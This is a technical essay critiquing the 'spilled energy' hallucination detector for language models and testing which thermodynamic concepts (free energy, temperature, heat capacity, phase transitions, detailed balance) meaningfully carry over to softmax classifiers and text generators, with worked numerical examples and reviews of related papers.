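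When the directions are opposite, a sum well above 100 means that either the right or the wrong answers tend to have a wider range of values, as they would if they had more tokens. For Llama-3-Instruct, the sum is 99 to 100 on IMDB, Winogrande and Winobias, 106 on Math and at least 130 on the other five datasets, which are also the ones where spilled energy does best.

In the most extreme case, marginal energy on MNLI with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scores 99.0 with the minimum and 100.0 with the maximum. Both scores are possible only if low minima and high maxima identify the same group of answers almost perfectly. A difference in token count between right and wrong answers is a more likely cause than knowledge of the correct answer. Some labels or answer formats may take more tokens than others.

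Length may not be the only explanation, since scores could also vary more from token to token in one group. Minut and colleagues cite research showing that length effects distort AUROC comparisons, but their tables don't include answer length as a baseline. Adding that baseline would be easy and could change the interpretation of the best results.

Locating the answer matters even more than the pooling rule. Averaged over the Llama and Mistral models, spilled energy scores 73.3 on the exact answer tokens and about 24 points less without localization, which is roughly chance. The logit baseline loses 9 points. Minut and colleagues trace the false alarms to punctuation and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible, so even a good one has a low probability. The detector therefore can't mark the false parts of a long response until something else has identified the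 claims.

### Why the difference need not be zero

Minut and colleagues call their method "mathematically principled" because they think the two terms of spilled energy should be equal. The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate, they leave "spilled energy" in their own math* repeats this claim, explaining that the two values describe the same quantity from two perspectives.

The argument starts from the chain rule of probability. If P(s) is the probability of the text so far, the probability of the next token is a ratio:

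p(y|s) = P(s′) / P(s)

In a product over many steps, P(s′) cancels because it is the numerator at one step and the denominator at the next. The softmax is also a ratio, exp q(s,y) / exp V(s). Minut and colleagues identify its numerator with P(s′) and its denominator with P(s), apart from a constant. At the next step, they also identify the softmax denominator, exp V(s′), with P(s′). If both identifications of P(s′) were right, q(s,y) would equal V(s′), and the spilled energy would be zero.

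But two equal fractions can have different numerators, as 1/2 and 3/6 do. The softmax determines only the ratio, so the shift added to all the logits can be different for every context. The product of the softmax probabilities is the probability of the text whatever the shifts are, so no term has to cancel between the softmax at one step and the next.

For example, suppose a model with two tokens, a and b, has logits (2, 0) at the first step, where it picks a, and (1, 1) at the second. The LSE at the second step is 1.69, so the spilled energy of a is 2 − 1.69 = 0.31. The table shows this model and three others with different logits.

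| Version | Logits, first step | Logits, second step | Spilled energy of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 added at the second step | 2, 0 | 4, 4 | −2.69 |
| log probabilities as logits | −0.13, −2.13 | −0.69, −0.69 | −0.13 |
| zero spill | −0.13, −2.13 | −0.82, −0.82 | 0 |

All four versions give the token "a" a probability of 0.88 at the first step and each token 0.5 at the second. They generate the same texts with the same frequencies and make the same mistakes.

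The last row follows a recipe that works for any language model. Replace its logits with

q(s,y) = log P(s) + log p(y|s)

The probabilities p(y|s) sum to one, so the LSE in context s is log P(s). In the next context it is log P(s′), which equals log P(s) + log p(y|s), the logit of the token just chosen. Every spill is therefore zero, and the output stays the same. This also works for a model that gets every answer wrong, so zero spilled energy can't be a sign of truth or even of good language modeling.

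Nothing pushes real networks towards this version. The LSE would have to fall along with the log probability of the text. If that log probability averaged −0.5 per token, the LSE would fall by 500 over 1,000 tokens. Gemma 2 caps its final logits at ±30, so its LSE can vary by at most 60, and the spills in such a text could stay at zero for only about 120 tokens. Z-loss pulls the LSE towards zero in every context, which instead brings spilled energy closer to the log probability of the token.

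### The proof in the appendix

Minut and colleagues support their claim with a proof that two partition functions are equal. They write the probability of s′ as exp q(s,y) / Z, where Z sums exp q(s,y) over all contexts and next tokens, and the probability of s as exp V(s) / Z̃, where Z̃ sums exp V(s) over all contexts. The two sums are equal because exp V(s) is by definition the sum of exp q(s,y) over the next tokens.

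Both sums, however, use the logits of the same step. Spilled energy compares a logit from one step with the LSE of the next, and the proof doesn't connect them. The proof also assumes step two of the energy reading, the disputed claim that exp V(s) is proportional to the probability of the context. If the logits after b in the example are also (1, 1), the LSE is the same after a and after b. The two contexts would then be equally likely under this assumption, but the first softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

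Minut and colleagues acknowledge that neither the architecture nor the loss forces the two terms to match, but maintain that the terms should match "given the language modeling objective". That objective is cross-entropy, which has the same value for all four versions in the table.

The paper's analysis of temperature contains another counterexample. As the temperature grows, all the logits approach zero and the spilled energy approaches −log K, where K is the vocabulary size. A model whose logits are all zero gives every token equal probability. No model could do better on text made of uniformly random tokens, yet with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this model's spilled energy would be −11.8 at every step.

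The same conclusion follows from the conversion by Blondel and colleagues, in which q(s,y) − V(s′) is the local score r of every token before the end token. Any choice of local scores corresponds to a valid language model, so r can take any value, and a nonzero r is not a discrepancy in the model's probabilities. They also note that one can put the entire score of a text on its last token, as the zero-spill logits do, but this is only one of infinitely many ways to divide the score among the tokens.

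### What could produce the signal

Spilled energy may still help to find errors, as an empirical regularity of certain models. Since the logit equals the log probability plus the LSE, the score splits into two parts:

spilled energy = log p(y|s) + [V(s) − V(s′)]

The first part is the ordinary log probability of the token, which other detectors already use. It is low for a planted digit and for "Sydney", so it alone could explain the arithmetic test and most of the illustrations. It is also low at the start of a sentence, where the false alarms occur.

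The second part is the change in the LSE from one step to the next, and it has two sources. One is how uneven the next-token probabilities are, since V(s′) tends to be high when the model is nearly certain how to continue after the answer. For example, a model might be surer of the next token after "Rome" than after "Sydney". That would be information about the answer, but it would also be available from the probabilities at the two steps.

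The other source is the average logit, which might track how familiar a subject is but could just as well depend on whether the token is a digit, a name or a full stop. Subtracting one step's LSE from another's removes a constant shared by all contexts, which is an advantage over Semantic Energy, but it doesn't remove shifts that differ between contexts.

For the base Llama model, the logits and spilled energy both have results with the minimum, so comparing them shows the effect of subtracting V(s′). The subtraction raises the AUROC on Math from 43.0 to 74.4 but lowers it on Movies from 99.9 to 62.0. On most of the other datasets, the AUROC changes by less than 11 points, and the average falls by about 4. If V(s′) carried a general signal of error, its effect should be more consistent.

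The pooling rule also affects how much the LSE matters. If one adds up the spilled energies of consecutive answer tokens instead of taking the minimum, every LSE between the first and the last cancels:

sum of spilled energies = sum of log probabilities + V(before the answer) − V(after the answer)

Suppose the LSE differs by 5 between the two ends of an answer. This changes the average score per token by 2.5 if the answer has two tokens, but by only 0.25 if it has 20. The average score of a long answer is therefore close to its average log probability. Shifts in the LSE don't cancel when taking the minimum, so a large shift at a single token can decide the score.

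A better experiment would compare four scores on the same answer tokens with the same pooling: the log probability, spilled energy computed from raw logits, spilled energy computed after subtracting each step's average logit, and the number of tokens. If the log probability did as well as spilled energy, the LSE would be unnecessary. If only the raw-logit version did better than the log probability, the average logit would carry useful information that the softmax discards.

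The answer matters most for confident errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of spurious correlations in synthetic training data and found that these correlations lead to high-confidence hallucinations that evade detection. A score that depends mainly on log probability would miss such errors. Spilled energy would catch them only if the LSE still carried a signal when the model gives a false answer a high probability, and neither the planted sums nor the benchmark averages test for that.

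## Which parts of the physics carry over

The equations that link energy, entropy and temperature in physics apply unchanged to a softmax. But unlike a physical system, a classifier doesn't exchange heat with its surroundings, settle into equilibrium or do work, so conclusions that depend on these processes don't follow from the equations.

### The identity that holds

Take the energies E_k = −f_k of K labels, a temperature T and any probabilities q_k that sum to one. The free energy of q is its mean energy minus T times its entropy:

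G(q) = Σ q_k E_k + T Σ q_k log q_k

Let p be the softmax of f/T, with denominator Z = Σ exp(f_k/T). Taking logarithms of the softmax gives E_k = −T log p_k − T log Z, and substituting this into G gives

G(q) = −T log Z + T · KL(q ‖ p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so the softmax is the only minimizer. The minimum is −T log Σ exp(f_k/T), which equals F when T = 1.

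For example, if two labels have logits 2 and 0 at T = 1, then Z = 8.389, log Z = 2.127, and the softmax gives the first label a probability of 0.881.

| Probability of the first label | Mean energy | Entropy | G | G minus the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | −1.000 | 0.693 | −1.693 | 0.434 |
| 0.881 | −1.762 | 0.365 | −2.127 | 0 |
| 0.950 | −1.900 | 0.199 | −2.099 | 0.028 |
| 1.000 | −2.000 | 0 | −2.000 | 0.127 |

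At T = 2 the minimum moves to a probability of 0.731, where G is −2.627, or −2 log(e + 1).

Rubin (2026), in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Exact Separable Log-Partition Decompositions*, proves a converse for T = 1. A function of q must be the free energy if it never falls below −log Z, equals −log Z when q is the softmax, and splits into two terms, one that depends on the logits and one that depends on a reference distribution (here the uniform one). Rubin also notes that constants added to all the log-weights are "pure normalization", so the theorem determines the formula for free energy, but its level for each input is still arbitrary.

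### Term by term

| Term | In physics | In a network | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | a measurable property of every state | the negative logit | differences between labels of one input |
| Temperature | a property that bodies in thermal contact come to share | the number that divides the logits | the formula, but not a way to measure T |
| Partition function | the sum of exp(−E/T) over a system's states | the softmax denominator | everything, including the derivatives |
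| Free energy | mean energy minus T times entropy, which limits the work a system can do | −T times the log of the denominator | the identity, but not the work |
| Entropy | how widely a system spreads over its states | how widely the probabilities spread over the labels | the formula |
| Equilibrium | the distribution a system settles into | the softmax output | the distribution, but not the settling |

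### Why inputs have no measurable energy

In a gas-filled cylinder, the difference in free energy between two piston positions can be measured as the work needed to push the piston slowly from one to the other, but a classifier has no equivalent measurement. The piston's position x is an external condition, like a classifier's input, and the states of the gas correspond to the labels. A spring attached to the piston adds the same energy c(x) to every state of the gas at position x. Like a common shift of the logits, this leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the force needed to move the piston and therefore the work measured.

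A classifier has no piston to push. Its probabilities determine energy differences between labels of the same input, but none between inputs.

In physics, F(x) can also be treated as the energy of x if the piston moves freely in the same surroundings as the gas, because its position then has a probability proportional to exp(−F(x)/T). If someone clamps the piston instead, we can't infer from F how often they choose each position. A classifier's inputs are like the clamped piston, since photographers and dataset builders choose them without regard to the network's energies. JEM's Langevin sampler does simulate a free piston, but only for the images it generates.

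### Temperature, equilibrium and conservation

A thermometer can measure the temperature of a gas, but a classifier's T depends on the rule for choosing it. Mattei and Loureiro describe a rule that picks the T at which average confidence equals accuracy, which can differ from the T given by the usual cross-entropy fit for the same network. T also has no meaning apart from the scale of the logits, because doubling every logit has the same effect as halving T. Mattei and Loureiro trace the parameter to Cox's 1958 statistical test of calibration, in which a multiplier of 1 on the logits meant that the probabilities needed no correction.

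Equilibrium has a literal counterpart in the Boltzmann machine, but a classifier computes its softmax directly instead of settling into it.

Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026) add the missing dynamics to a transformer's attention weights, which are also softmax outputs. In *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, they let the weights move gradually towards lower free energy. They prove that the weights converge to the softmax from any positive starting point if the token representations stay fixed. When the representations change, the weights still depend on earlier scores, so they lag behind the current softmax, unlike the weights in a standard transformer.

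Lee-Jenkins studies a simpler dynamics for next-token probabilities, without claiming that real decoders follow it:

dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − average f) / T

where the average uses the current probabilities. The paper says that this converges to the softmax, but it doesn't. With logits 2 and 0 and T = 1, starting from equal probabilities, the probability of the first token is 1/(1 + e^(−2t)). It passes the softmax value of 0.881 at t = 1 and continues towards 1. The equation leaves out the entropy. Replacing each f_i with f_i − T log p_i, in the average as well, makes the softmax the endpoint.

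Conservation of energy has no counterpart. The total energy of an isolated physical system stays constant when its state changes. A language model computes a new set of logits for each token, so no total energy is conserved from one token to the next.

### HalluField

Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *HalluField*, base a hallucination detector on the first law of thermodynamics, which relates a change in a system's internal energy to heat and work. They hypothesize that false answers are unstable, high-energy configurations of tokens. The procedure is:

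1. Ask the question at the normal temperature and record the answer's token probabilities.
2. Ask it again at several temperatures, usually 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and sample 50 answers at each.
3. For each answer, compute a "free energy", which is −log of its probability, and an "entropy", which is the sum of the next-token entropies along the answer.
4. Add up the changes relative to the original answer, with weights that depend on the temperature.

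They tested nine language models on four question-answering datasets. These are the average AUROCs over the 36 combinations:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy of sampled answers | 0.716 |
| HalluField | 0.776 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.779 |
| HalluField plus semantic entropy | 0.798 |

HalluField on its own therefore matches semantic entropy, and combining them does slightly better than either. The better method varies by model. On biomedical questions, HalluField beat semantic entropy by 0.78 to 0.68 for Mistral-7B-Instruct but lost by 0.63 to 0.73 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each AUROC comes from 500 questions, so its standard error is about 0.02. HalluField's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a second language model to group the answers by meaning. Excluding the time to generate the answers, that grouping takes about 41 seconds per question,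 while HalluField's arithmetic takes a ten-thousandth of a second.

The physics doesn't explain these results, partly because −log of an answer's probability isn't a free energy. A free energy is a property of the whole distribution, and −log p for one state is that state's energy minus the free energy, divided by T. The average of −log p over a model's own samples is the entropy. In the two-label example above, this average is 0.365, while the free energy is −2.127. Vu and colleagues add T times the entropy to −log p to get the "internal energy", so at T = 1 they count the entropy twice on average.

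The score also includes the change in "free energy" twice, as the "base variation" and as the "change in potential". The two are equal if none of the new answers repeats the original. The base variation is weighted by T, and the changes in potential and entropy are each weighted by 1/T². These weights don't come from any thermodynamic formula, but they fit the observation that the change in potential separates true from false answers better at low temperatures and the base variation does so better at high temperatures.

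The theory even predicts the effect in the wrong direction. Vu and colleagues argue that raising the temperature should change the internal energy of a false answer very little, because that energy is already high, and should change the internal energy of a correct answer a lot. Their appendix reports the opposite, with all three quantities higher for hallucinated answers across the models, datasets and temperatures shown. They nevertheless describe this result as agreeing with their hypothesis.

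HalluField can be described entirely without physics. It reruns the question at higher temperatures and flags the original answer as suspect if the new answers are much less probable than the original and the next-token entropy rises steeply. Varying the temperature may well be useful, since HalluField beats ordinary entropy by 6 points using only token probabilities. Comparing it with a simple regression on the same probabilities and entropies would help test whether its particular formula matters.

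### Heat capacity and phase transitions

Other researchers define a thermodynamic quantity for generated text, measure it and check whether it behaves as it does in physics. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) use the negative log of a text's probability at T = 1 as its energy. They generate texts at other temperatures and measure the heat capacity, which is the rate at which the mean energy changes with T. In equilibrium, the heat capacity equals the variance of the energy divided by T², so it can't be negative.

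For a 70-million-parameter Pythia model continuing one prompt by ten tokens, the heat capacity was negative at some temperatures near zero, because the model applies T to each token and not to the whole text. In the earlier example of four texts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, lowering the token temperature from 1 to 0.5 also raises the mean energy, from 1.33 to 1.40, whereas lowering the temperature of the whole text reduces it to 1.21. A negative heat capacity is direct evidence that the texts don't follow an equilibrium distribution with this energy.

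Arnold and colleagues also found two sharp changes in the output for this prompt. The output was nearly deterministic below about T = 0.02, varied but sensible from there to about 0.5, and disordered above that. They suggest that the upper change is a crossover rather than a true phase transition, since a model that draws words by frequency alone, with no interaction between them, also showed such a change. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports a negative specific heat in the nonsense phase of models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It also reports that models with 7 to 32 billion parameters behaved more like a magnet losing its order.

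The best evidence for a true transition comes from longer texts. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, 2024) generated texts with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, labelled each word by its part of speech and measured how the correlation between proper nouns changes with distance. At T = 0.4 the correlation levelled off above zero, because the text repeats itself. At T = 1.6 it died out quickly. At T = 1 it fell as a power law with exponent −0.2. The summed correlation kept growing with text length below T ≈ 1 and levelled off above it, as expected at a phase transition. The pattern was absent at the start of training but appeared after about a hundred steps. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language lies near a critical point.

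Power-law correlations alone wouldn't show that a language model has a phase transition. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) replaced the trained model with an artificial grammar whose next-token probabilities they could compute exactly. In texts of 1,024 tokens, correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, and no transition appeared. The grammar arranges each text as a tree, and the path between two tokens along the tree grows only as the logarithm of their distance r in the text. Correlations that decay exponentially along the tree, as e^(−a log r), therefore decay as r^(−a) in the text. The grammar has a fixed tree and doesn't produce the ordered phase that Nakaishi and colleagues observed at low temperatures, so the transition in trained models may still be real.

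### Detailed balance and the direction of time

In equilibrium, the flow from any state to another equals the flow back. This condition, called detailed balance, is testable because it constrains the rates around a loop. If a system moves from A to B twice as readily as from B to A, and from B to C three times as readily as from C to B, it must move from A to C six times as readily as from C to A. Each state then has a potential, and the log of the ratio between the forward and backward rates for two states is the difference in their potentials.

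Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested whether detailed balance holds in agents that feed a model's output back in as its next input. In one task, the model received a word whose letters sum to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and had to produce another such word. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words in about 20,000 attempts. In all 140 three-word loops with rates measured in both directions, the rates were consistent with detailed balance within the errors. Those errors are large because there were only about 31 attempts per starting word on average, so the test could miss moderate violations.

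A second agent proposed formulas to fit data. The log ratios of its transition rates correlated at 0.92 with differences in potential, but Song and colleagues had fitted the potential to the same transitions. They also built an agent to show that detailed balance can fail, so the results aren't true by definition.

In this setting, each output becomes the next input, so the agent moves between inputs, which a classifier does not do. The rates of those moves make potential differences between inputs measurable. Because the potential comes from observed behaviour rather than the level of the logits, adding the same constant to all of an input's logits can't affect it.

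A related measure, entropy production, compares the probability of a sequence with that of its reversal. It is zero on average for a process that looks the same forwards and backwards. Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, computed it for GPT-2. When reversing the order of the tokens, the result mostly reflected that backwards text is ungrammatical. Reversing the order of the sentences was more informative, because the values tended to be higher for texts in which each sentence describes a consequence of the previous one. Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger model, showed the same pattern.

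*Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (Taguchi, 2026) confirmed the pattern in five models by scoring all 24 orders of each text's four sentences. Causal order accounted for 71% to 93% of how far the original order ranked above the middle. That share fell to between 0% and 21% when the tokens were rearranged without first adding a space before the opening word, which left some tokens in forms that the tokenizer would not have produced.

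Taguchi then tested masked models, which can fill in the same text from left to right or from right to left. If a model's probabilities were fully consistent, both directions would give the text the same probability. The difference between the two therefore has a natural zero, as an entropy production should, but it separated causal from non-causal texts only weakly. In two of these models, Taguchi also tried reversing the sentences, which separated the texts clearly, even though this score resembles an entropy production less because it has no such zero for an individual text.
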